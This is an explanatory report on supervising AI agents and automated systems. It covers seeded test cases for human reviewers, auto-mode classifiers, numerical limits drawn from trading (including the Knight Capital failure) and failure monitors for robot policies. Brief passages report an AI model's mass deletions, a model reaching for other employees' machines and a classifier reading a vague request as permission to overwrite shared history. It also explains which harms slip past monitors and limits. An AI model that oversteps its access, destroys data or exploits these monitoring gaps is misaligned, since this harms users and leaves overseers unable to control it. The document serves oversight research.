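Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Threat Image Projection adds pictures of weapons or explosives to the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. The equivalent for agents is to insert harmful actions or transcripts into the reviewers' normal queue. This would also supply GovAI's figure for the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate.

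The test cases should be real records with one harmful change, so that reviewers cannot spot them by style or length. They should include several types of harm, such as one plainly destructive command, an action that breaks an earlier instruction, and harm spread over a whole task. They should also include unusual but harmless cases, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Several experts should agree on the right answers beforehand, because if they disagree about a case, a reviewer who approves it has not clearly made a mistake. Turan had three AI personas label the same 125 actions, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

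Approving an inserted test case must have no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewers can know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The test cases should appear at random points in a shift. For each one, the operator should record the number of cases already reviewed, the minutes spent, the type of harm and the decision.

Testing reviewers changes their behaviour, partly for the better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10 per cent of the displays contained one. When the researchers mixed 50 known targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary displays, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. This confirmed earlier experiments in which, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,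 a block of frequent targets with feedback was the only one of seven remedies that worked, though it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase.

The benefit did not spread to other targets. When students searched for both T and O but every inserted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this, because students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently inserted letter. Reviewers who often see inserted password thefts may likewise improve only at noticing password thefts, and their test score would then overstate their ability to catch a skewed analysis. The operator can guard against this by varying the types it inserts and reserving a few to insert rarely and without feedback.

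### How much a test result proves

Even a perfect score leaves a good deal of doubt. If reviewers miss none of n inserted cases, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible with 95 per cent confidence satisfies:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers catch all 60 test cases, the upper limit on their miss rate, m, is 4.9 per cent, so they could still be missing about 1 harmful case in 20. One miss in 60 raises the limit to about 7.7 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a miss. If reviewers do 100 reviews a week and 5 of them are tests, 60 cases take 12 weeks and 300 take more than a year.

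Splitting the results by type makes the limits on the miss rate much weaker. If the 60 cases include 15 of each of four types, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 18 per cent for each type. Detecting a decline over a shift also takes many cases. The operator needs about 80 cases early in the shift and 80 late to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that recognition falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

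These calculations treat the cases as independent, which is doubtful if a few people review all of them. A reviewer who never opens the scripts that a command runs will miss every case where the problem is in a script, and nobody could detect that habit from a careful colleague's 60 good results. Anthropic avoided the problem by testing each person once. An operator with five reviewers would get only five results that way, so it should report the results for each reviewer and be wary of the combined figure.

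The operator can use the results to limit each person's workload. Suppose the operator inserts 30 cases into each third of a 60-review shift, and reviewers catch 27 in the first third, 26 in the second and 18 in the last.

| Position in the shift (all values invented) | Caught | Recognition rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews 1 to 20 | 27 of 30 | 90% | 73–98% |
| Reviews 21 to 40 | 26 of 30 | 87% | 69–96% |
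| Reviews 41 to 60 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 41–77% |

An operator who wants a recognition rate of at least 80 per cent would set a provisional cap of 40 reviews per shift and keep testing, because the first two ranges extend below 80 per cent. The cap should come with a minimum time per review, because reviewers could otherwise stay within it and still skim. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue, and the operator could use results like these to decide when to rotate. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens to the forty-first case. It can go to another reviewer or wait until the next shift, and if neither is possible, the agent has to stop.

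### When software should decide instead

For routine commands, the case for an automatic reviewer is strong. Anthropic reports how the testers' decisions and the classifier's overlapped, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but a person would have had to answer every prompt. If the two made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were evidently hard for both to recognise as dangerous, perhaps because they looked like ordinary development work. Multiplying the two miss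 rates therefore slightly underestimates how many dangerous commands both miss.

A person who knows the project might complement the classifier better than these testers did. Anthropic examined real cases of overreach that the classifier missed and found that it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user who wrote the request knows what it meant, but the paid testers did not. This suggests sending a person the cases where the danger is clear but it is uncertain whether the user gave permission.

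The set of real cases leaves out harm that both people and software missed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a person or software had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore can't show how often both miss the same harm. Operators can measure this by inserting cases, at least for the kinds of harm they think of.

An automatic reviewer and the agent it checks may also make the same errors. In He and colleagues' study of one company, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end and reviewed 84 per cent. If both models misunderstand the same security rule, one may write a flaw and the other may approve it. A reviewing model from a different developer might have different weaknesses, but that needs testing too, ideally with mistakes the agent has really made.

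Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode's classifier. Its experiment suggests that this works only if users see few approval requests, because someone who sees a high-stakes request after fifty routine ones will probably approve it. Letting software decide the routine cases therefore helps protect human review of the important ones. The operator should still have people review a random sample of what the software approves.

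A human reviewer who works alongside the software should be chosen for their ability to catch the cases it misses. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 200 inserted cases. A reviewer who catches 160 of the 200 but none of those 20 leaves the combined misses at 20. A reviewer who catches only 100, including 15 of the 20, reduces the combined misses to 5.

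## Setting automatic limits for actions too fast to review

A shell command can usually wait a few seconds while a classifier reasons about it, but a stock order or a motor command often cannot. Firms that run systems this fast use simple software to check every action against numerical limits. People set the limits and respond when the system reaches one. They review the accumulated result, such as the shares a firm holds at the end of the day, rather than individual actions.

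A rate limit caps how much an agent may do in a given time. A total limit caps the running sum, and a stop limit halts the agent until a person restarts it. Rate and total limits, together with the speed of human response, give an upper bound on the loss:

largest loss before a person steps in = the smaller of (rate limit × response time) and (total limit)

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to £50 an hour and staff check its account once a day. It can spend at most £1,200 between checks, or £500 if it also has a total limit of £500. Unlike the detection chain, this bound does not depend on anyone recognising harm. It holds even for an untrustworthy agent, provided the agent cannot change the limit or the count of what it has spent.

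### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The router split each customer order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this too, using a counter of shares traded to stop once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician missed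 one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the technician's work. When the market opened, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

The executions averaged about 100 shares and came at roughly 1,500 a second. A reviewer who looked at just one would probably have seen an ordinary trade, and reviewing all of them at 30 seconds each would have taken over 33,000 hours.

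Comparing the router's output with its input would have revealed the fault almost immediately. For each customer order, software can require that:

shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares the customer ordered

The open orders matter because a fast router can send many more orders before the first trades are confirmed. This check needs no estimate of what counts as unusual, since the customer's order sets the limit. It would also have made human review feasible, with at most 212 alarms to check instead of 4 million executions. Knight had no such check on the router. Another part of its system registered that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this information on.

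The firm's total position would also have shown the problem. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning them. Adding the two gives a gross position of $6.65 billion, but subtracting one from the other leaves only $0.35 billion, about 5 per cent of the gross figure.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a gross limit of $2 million. If the position grew evenly, it passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so the orders continued. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the gross position. At that rate, a position of $20 million, ten times the account's limit, would have cost about $1.4 million. Knight knew how to build automatic stops, because one of its trading groups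 had them for certain strategies.

Knight had no automatic stop and relied on people watching a display of its positions. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the display raised no alerts and did not show the limits, so they had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate during the failure. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

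Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had already sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. An alarm needs someone assigned to answer it and a rule for what that person should do.

Knight had no written instruction to disconnect the router before investigating a failure. Its technical staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the problem worse. Such an instruction would have helped more than a faster diagnosis.

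Human review of the limits was also poor. The SEC found that Knight's compliance assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

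### The present trading rules

That rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), already applied to Knight at the time of the failure. It requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look wrong in price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

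FINRA, the organisation that supervises US brokers, still finds firms with similar weaknesses. Some set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business, or examine each control separately and overlook a customer's combined activity across several exchanges. Others exclude certain types of order from their price checks, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. Knight had a comparable gap. Its price cap of 9.5 per cent above or below the market did not cover orders for the opening auction received before the market opened, which included all 212 customer orders.

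The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), which covers firms that trade by algorithm, is more specific about how the limits work. Before an order reaches a market, software must check its price, value and volume, and must limit the number of messages the firm sends. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, whether or not anyone has traded against it. A separate throttle disables the trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, and a designated member of staff has to turn the system back on.

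Firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Knight averaged about 7,400 executions every five seconds, so an alert is useful mainly after an automatic limit has stopped or slowed the orders.

In an emergency, a firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every market at once. To cancel only some of them, it has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades, so it would have stopped Knight's losses from growing but left the firm with the trades it had already made.

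ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains how supervisors should apply these requirements. It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. Changing a hard block requires a review involving risk and compliance staff, and traders may not avoid one by splitting a large order. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader take an active step to continue, such as re-entering the order. This may discourage automatic approval, but Claude Code's permission prompts also required an active response, and users accepted nearly all of them.

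ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to check the running total of child orders against the parent. ESMA says this is to prevent loops in the algorithm that executes the order. Knight's failure was essentially such a loop. The briefing followed a 2024 review of trading controls across the EU, prompted by a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. The review found that most firms had controls, but their quality and management varied. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, so the legal force comes from the underlying rules.

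### Supervising a strategy instead of an order

A firm may send millions of orders a day, but these come from far fewer trading strategies. ESMA therefore asks firms to test and supervise the strategy, which it defines as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective by itself, through one or more algorithms. The objective might be to buy a large block of shares cheaply, or to profit from price differences between two exchanges. Supervisors must be able to observe a strategy's behaviour and tell the strategy apart from the firm's others, so that they can trace a disorderly burst of orders to its source.

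ESMA warns against defining the unit too broadly, for example by treating trades in many instruments and on many exchanges as one strategy. If a hypothetical strategy covers 50 markets and has a daily limit of £100 million, a fault could raise trading in one market from its normal £100,000 to tens of millions of pounds without reaching the limit. Defining the unit too narrowly is also a problem. A firm that claims 1,000 strategies, each with a limit of £1 million, could trade £1 billion in total, and its staff could not review 1,000 sets of results carefully. In either case, the firm also needs a limit on its total trading.

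Operators of other agents could choose a similar unit. A company might supervise "issuing refunds to retail customers" as one activity, with its own limits and tests, even if several agents share the work. People can then approve the activity, which stays the same from one refund to the next.

The approval can become outdated, though. Firms have to retest a strategy after a material change, such as a new way of choosing prices, different risk thresholds or a retrained machine-learning component. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when a change raises the average order size by more than 5 per cent. Ten successive 4 per cent increases would not trigger a retest, but together they would raise it by 48 per cent. The firm can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, instead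 of with the previous version.

### Keeping a robot inside a safe set

A fixed cap on speed or force is a crude limit for a robot, because the same command can be harmless in the middle of a room and dangerous next to a wall. A safety filter checks each command against a set of safe states and changes or blocks it if necessary. The state of a simple wheeled robot might be its distance from the wall and its speed.

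It is not enough to call every state safe in which the robot has yet to hit anything. A robot 1 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second (m/s) has not hit it. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s², it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. The safe set must contain only states from which the robot can remain safe. Engineers express this as a condition:

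for every state in the safe set, at least one permitted command keeps the next state in the set

If the robot starts inside the set and the filter passes only commands that keep it there, the robot never leaves, because a suitable command always exists. This holds for any AI model proposing the commands, even one that is badly trained or hostile.

For the robot and the wall, let v be the speed, a the strongest braking and d the distance. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), and it must not exceed d:

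v²/(2a) ≤ d, so v ≤ √(2ad)

With a = 2 m/s² and d = 1 metre, the robot must stay at or below √4, or 2 m/s.

This assumes the brakes act instantly. If the robot continues at the same speed for a time t before braking, the condition becomes vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d. With a check every 50 milliseconds, the highest safe speed at 1 metre falls slightly, to 1.90 m/s. If the robot has to finish a half-second action chunk before it can react, the limit is 1.24 m/s. If a person needs five seconds to respond, it is 0.20 m/s, and with a 30-second review it is about 0.03 m/s. A person could therefore approve every movement in principle, but only if the robot moved very slowly.

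Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the wall at 1.9 m/s, and its AI model proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next 50 milliseconds. The robot would then be about 0.904 metres away and moving at 1.95 m/s, but the highest safe speed at that distance is 1.90 m/s. The filter replaces the command with the closest one that satisfies the condition, which is roughly to hold the current speed. At the next check, the robot will have to start braking.

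A filter can also make the robot slow down earlier and more gently. Let h be the spare distance, d − v²/(2a), which is positive inside the safe set. The filter can require that:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The designer chooses the constant α, which limits how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. The maximum rate at which h may fall shrinks as h does, so h never goes below zero. At 1 metre and 1.5 m/s, h is about 0.44 metres. With α = 2 per second, the filter makes the robot brake by at least 0.83 m/s². With α = 4 per second, it lets the robot hold its speed for now and brake harder later. Full braking keeps h constant, so the robot can always satisfy the requirement while it is inside the set.

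The Simplex architecture is another arrangement, which adds a simpler backup controller. At each step, switching software checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the AI model stayed in charge for one more step. If not, the backup takes over. For the robot near the wall, the backup could just apply the brakes. Engineers can verify such a controller far more thoroughly than a large neural network because it does very little. They also have to verify the switching software and the assumptions about the brakes.

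Switching interrupts the task more than a small correction does. To avoid rapid changes back and forth, designers usually return control only once there is some margin, for example when the robot's speed is below 80 per cent of the limit. Switching and correcting both give people a manageable number of events to review. A robot that receives 20 commands a second gets 72,000 an hour, but the filter may intervene in only a few episodes. If interventions rise from two a day to twenty, the model, the robot or the room has probably changed. ESMA similarly expects trading firms to record how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they revise the limits.

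### When a limit misses harm or causes it

Automatic limits catch only harms that someone has defined numerically. The robot's filter keeps it away from the wall, but will let it put a plate on the floor or pour water into a toaster (learned failure monitors try to recognise some mistakes of this kind). Similarly, the EU trading rules do not rely on order limits to prevent market manipulation, in which someone places orders to mislead other traders, because the price and size of each order may be normal. The rules instead require firms to use surveillance software that looks for suspicious patterns. Alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual, and staff then investigate them.

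The numbers the filter uses also have to be correct. If a sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 20 centimetres, the filter allows 2 m/s when the true distance is 0.8 metres, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s even with full braking. If the distance is correct but the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 1 m/s², it hits at 1.4 m/s. The filter's mathematics is still valid in both cases, but one of its inputs is wrong. In October 2011, less than a year before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also run on out-of-date data.

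Operators can reduce such errors by measuring the same thing in two independent ways. EU firms must reconcile their own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other partners, in real time if the partners supply data that way. Once a year, they must also test whether their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A test like that might have revealed that Knight's position display fell behind under load.

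Stopping can do damage as well. A two-legged robot may fall over if someone cuts its power. A trading firm that buys one asset and sells another to offset the risk is exposed if the system stops between the two trades. The EU rules therefore require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to have a plan for the orders and positions that remain. The safe-set condition also applies to software, since the operator needs a safe way to stop from every state the agent may reach. For example, an agent that moves customer records to a new database should copy and check them before it deletes the originals, so that stopping it partway through doesn't lose the records.

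Limits that are too strict also cause unnecessary stops. Suppose an operator stops any agent that tries to send more than 40 e-mails in a day, and an agent doing harmless work would exceed that limit on one day in 1,000. With 500 such agents, the limit causes one false stop every two days on average. The operator may then raise the limit until the stops disappear. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes brokers that found it hard to block mistaken orders without obstructing normal trading. Some raised a customer's limit before an expected busy period and never reset it. Software can restore the old limit at a set time, so that keeping the higher one requires a new decision.

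### Limits for software agents

Several limits used in trading apply fairly directly to agents that work with ordinary software. All of them should run outside the agent's control. The values in the table are invented.

| What the limit counts | Who or what can enforce it | Possible limit | Harm that stays below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | The payment provider | £50 an hour and £500 per task | A £40 payment to the wrong person |
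| Data sent | The company's network gateway | 10 megabytes a day to outside addresses | One password or confidential sentence |
| Deletions | The storage system | 20 files an hour, with a stop at 100 | The loss of one irreplaceable file |
| Machines reached | The network's access controls | Only the three machines that the task needs | Misuse of one of those three |

Spending is the closest match, because amounts add up and the payment provider can refuse a transaction whatever the agent does. A limit on deletions helps mainly against large accidents. A cap on cancelled jobs would have reduced the damage from Mythos Preview's mass deletions even if nobody had read the flags. The storage system can also keep deleted files for 30 days, which gives people time to find a single important file whose deletion stayed under the cap.

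A fixed list of the machines a model may connect to works better than a limit on their number, because reaching even one unexpected machine can be serious. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, tried to connect to machines belonging to other employees. The operator can stop the model at its first attempt to connect to a machine outside the list and send that attempt to a person. If the list is accurate, such attempts should be rare enough for someone to investigate each one.

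The limits also have to cover groups of agents. If 1,200 agents may each spend £50 an hour, together they can spend £60,000 an hour without any of them exceeding its limit. FINRA's criticism of brokers that look at their controls one by one applies here too. A company needs a combined limit for all its agents, including any helper agents they start.

The most precise limits come from the task itself, as they would have at Knight. If a customer service agent is authorized to refund three orders, software can block a fourth refund without knowing whether four is normal. Many requests, such as "Clean up old branches", don't give a number. If the user approves a plan that lists 14 branches, software can restrict the agent to those, but the user still has to notice if one of them is wrong.

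Some harms don't change any of these numbers. An agent can skew a financial analysis, write a security flaw into a program or give a customer false medical advice without spending more, sending more data or reaching another machine. A quota on messages limits how many people receive bad advice, but it applies equally to good advice and bad. If an agent tells 300 customers that they have no right to a refund when they do, the log shows 300 messages of normal length to the correct recipients. To find the error, a person or a monitor that can judge meaning has to read at least one of the messages and compare it with the company's refund policy.

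## Reviewing robots and vehicles that act continuously

A person watching a robot arm could often see at once that it had picked up the wrong bottle, which a safety filter does not check. Few operators of a hundred robots could pay someone to watch each one, so most need software that detects trouble and alerts a person. Most such software checks for signs that the robot is failing at its task.

### From camera images to motor commands

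A vision-language-action model receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own measurements, such as its joint positions. It converts these into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The last part of the model turns the activations into motor commands. OpenVLA, for example, produces a movement token by token. π0.5 starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a whole action chunk.

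A reviewer can tell very little from one command alone. They need the scene to know what the movement will do and the instruction to know whether the user wanted it. For example, a command might turn the robot's wrist by two degrees while it holds a cup of coffee beans. If the cup is above a bowl, the beans start to fall into the bowl. If it is ten centimetres to the left, they fall on the table. If the user asked the robot to carry the cup instead of emptying it, both results are wrong.

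A chunk of commands shows where a movement is going. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses chunks of 100 commands for a robot with two arms. At 30 commands a second, a chunk covers 3.3 seconds, which is long enough to show that a gripper is heading for the lid of a box. Software can also draw the chunk on an image. The monitor in *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), built for two robot arms, calculates the gripper's future path and projects it onto the image from an overhead camera, as a strip wide enough to allow for the gripper's size. Only the software uses this strip, but a person could use it to see which objects the arm was about to reach.

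A reviewer who sees a chunk still can't see its result. Tang and Zhi point out that after a missed grasp, a model can keep producing smooth chunks that no longer advance the task, so an empty gripper may follow a smooth path to the box. The robot may also never carry out most of a chunk, in which case a reviewer who approved all of it would have approved movements that never happened. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2027) describes a system in which the robot executes five commands and then computes a new chunk, and discards the pending commands if a monitor raises an alarm.

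Song and colleagues' monitor also sorts the robot's recent behaviour into five stages: approach, align, grasp, move and place. A log of stages would be much easier to read than a log of chunks, and four grasps in a row would suggest that the robot keeps dropping something. The labels' reliability depends on the classifier, which learned them from a simulator that tracked the exact position of every object. When the classifier's confidence in a stage is below about 96 per cent, the system treats the stage as unknown.

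### What a monitor can inspect

Many monitors compare camera images with images from successful runs and raise an alarm if the scene looks unfamiliar. But robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested simulated robots on closing boxes of unusual sizes. The robots succeeded in 41 per cent of runs, and three similarity-based monitors raised an alarm in every successful run. Zhou and colleagues reduce such false alarms by counting only changes that fall inside the projected strip, persist for some time and do not come from the robot's own motion. Their monitor should ignore clutter at the edge of the table or a hand that passes through briefly, but respond to an obstacle that stays in the arm's path.

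A monitor can inspect the proposed actions instead. If a robot computes a two-second chunk of actions every half second, successive chunks overlap by 1.5 seconds. Agia's method, STAC, measures how much the predictions disagree over that overlap. It samples many possible chunks each time, because a model that is working correctly may steer left of an obstacle in one sample and right of it in the next. STAC adds up the disagreement over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95 per cent of successful runs stay below.

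STAC works well on erratic behaviour. In a simulated pushing task, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) was above 90 per cent. But it caught only 44 per cent of failures in tests where the robot mostly kept to a wrong course, for example by drifting away or stalling. Agia added a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the task is progressing, and the two methods together caught 93 per cent. With a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

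But video models are slow. The one in Agia's tests took 14 seconds on average to answer. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a smaller one at 2.3 seconds a step, compared with one millisecond for a detector that reads the robot model's activations. The robot has already computed these activations to move, so reading them takes almost no extra time.

Activation monitors often learn from whole runs labelled as successes or failures, even though a robot that drops a carrot at the last moment may have done everything else correctly. Park and colleagues train their detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one, and so that scores in a failed run are higher after the sharpest rise than before it. This method doesn't require anyone to mark the moment of failure. On kitchen tasks that the detector had not seen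 in training, its balanced accuracy with a real arm was 97 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the better version of SAFE, an earlier classifier. On new tasks in a simulator, the figures were 71 and 64 per cent, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how well the detector will work in another.

### A probe for task progress

A detector trained on failures needs failures to learn from, and these can be expensive to collect with real robots. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, use only successful runs. They label each moment of a run of length T with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe then learns to estimate that share from π0.5's activations. The probe is just a weighted sum:

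estimated share remaining = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations from one layer, and the weights w and the constant b are what the probe learns. The monitor compares the estimate with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length μ:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful runs last 300 steps on average. At step 150, half of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.8 of it remains, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if its threshold is lower. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

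Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs, 50 for each of six tasks, holding back a fifth to set the threshold. They then tested it on 600 other runs, half of which had failed, and marked by hand when each failure occurred. They evaluated the monitors with the same measure that Nagarajan and colleagues used for ledgers, on which guessing scores 0.5. They applied it to single moments and to whole runs, using the monitor's highest score in each run. To test the monitors on new tasks, they trained them on three of the six tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 combinations.

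| Monitor | What it inspects | Learned from failures? | Whole runs | Single moments | Whole runs, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Camera images | No | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
| FIPER, novelty of the scene | Camera images | No | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, uncertainty of the actions | Proposed actions | No | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 |
| STAC | Proposed actions | No | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.482 |
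| SAFE, simple network | Activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| SAFE, network with memory | Activations | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | Activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 |
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| Robometer, progress estimate | Camera images | Yes | 0.779 | 0.666 | Not tested |
| Robometer, success estimate | Camera images | Yes | 0.514 | 0.316 | Not tested |
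| Robometer, progress, retrained | Camera images | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | Not tested |
| Robometer, success, retrained | Camera images | Yes | 0.505 | 0.407 | Not tested |

Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The probe has about 2,000 parameters and runs more than 10,000 times faster.

The paper reports headline scores of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on a real robot, and describes them as matching or exceeding SAFE and Robometer. The simulation score is for single moments, and 7 of the other 11 monitors score higher on that measure, including both versions of SAFE and the retrained Robometer. The probe does much better on whole runs, where only three monitors beat its 0.909, all of them trained on failures. Delay is a likely reason for the gap. Every moment after the hand-marked failure counts as a failure, so the probe loses points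 while it is gradually falling behind. The whole-run score may also partly reflect how long runs last. The expected share remaining falls steadily regardless of what the robot does, so longer runs tend to reach higher scores, and a failed run can continue until the time limit.

The real-robot figure is harder to interpret because the probe's scores on the six real tasks average 0.72, but the printed average is 0.78. The probe's printed score on pouring coffee beans is 0.26, far worse than guessing, yet it scored 0.84 on that task after training only on the others. If 0.26 were a misprint for 0.62, the average would be exactly 0.78. But the other monitors' printed averages do not match their task scores either, and averaging the printed task scores puts the activation version of FAIL-Detect first, at 0.76. With only 20 runs per task, the safest reading is that the probe and this version of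 FAIL-Detect are about equally good on tasks they have trained on.

The probe's result on new tasks is more impressive. FAIL-Detect and the probe use the same activations, but on new tasks in simulation FAIL-Detect fell from 0.904 to 0.634 while the probe hardly changed. FAIL-Detect flags unfamiliar activations, which a new task produces even when the robot is working properly. Progress seems to look similar from one task to another. An operator whose robots often get new tasks therefore has good reason to prefer the probe, even though SAFE does slightly better on familiar ones.

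Checking actions for consistency may still be useful, despite STAC's scores near 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not explain the scores, but Agia's results suggest that π0.5 mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by reaching steadily for the wrong place. A stalled robot may even produce more consistent chunks than one that is succeeding, which would push the score below 0.5. The implementation may also have affected the scores. The latency given for STAC, 0.4 milliseconds, probably leaves out the time needed to draw many chunks from a large model. Park and colleagues tested STAC with the same model and simulator, drawing ten chunks a step, and its balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 62 per cent, which is poor but better than guessing.

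For an operator with a fixed audit budget, the probe's alarms matter more than its ranking of runs. At a threshold that gives false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs, the probe caught none of the failures in the first quarter of a run, 19 per cent by the halfway point and 64 per cent by the end. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, reviewers get 64 real alarms and 45 false ones. If the robots improve and only 10 runs fail, reviewers get about 6 real alarms and 50 false ones. The same monitor therefore becomes less useful to reviewers as the robots improve, which is the base-rate problem Axelsson described in intrusion detection.

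### Calling a person and returning control

An alarm helps only if someone can take over, and the robot then needs a rule for resuming. AutoIntervene, built by Tang and Zhi, has rules for both handing over control and resuming. It stores every moment of the successful runs on which the model trained, as camera images and the 40 commands that followed. Five times a second, it searches these stored moments for ones similar to the current images and the first 40 commands of the proposed chunk.

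It first finds the 16 stored moments that look most like the current one, requiring a match from every camera so that a good match from one can't make up for a bad match from another. Among these it picks the three whose commands are closest to the proposed ones, judging by whichever arm matches worse. This gives two numbers, the similarity of the images and the distance between the commands.

Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations held out of training. AutoIntervene rejects a proposal if the images are less similar, or the commands further away, than in 95 per cent of the moments in those demonstrations. After two rejections in a row, the operator gets control. The operator's pair of control arms has been moving in step with the robot's arms, so the operator can start correcting without first lining them up.

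The thresholds could reject between 5 and 10 per cent of the moments in good demonstrations. Rejections tend to cluster, but if they were independent, two in a row would occur every 22 to 84 seconds. There were no needless calls in 10 undisturbed runs of a lid-opening task, though with so few runs, the true share of runs with a needless call could still be as high as 26 per cent.

While the operator works, the model keeps proposing chunks in the background. It regains control after two acceptable proposals in a row, judged by stricter thresholds, with the 5 per cent tails widened to 30 per cent. The search now covers the entire memory, because the operator may have completed part of the task or gone back a step. The stricter standard stops control from switching rapidly back and forth. Software still decides when the operator's involvement ends. If harm is a concern as well as clumsiness,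 the system could require the operator to confirm the return of control.

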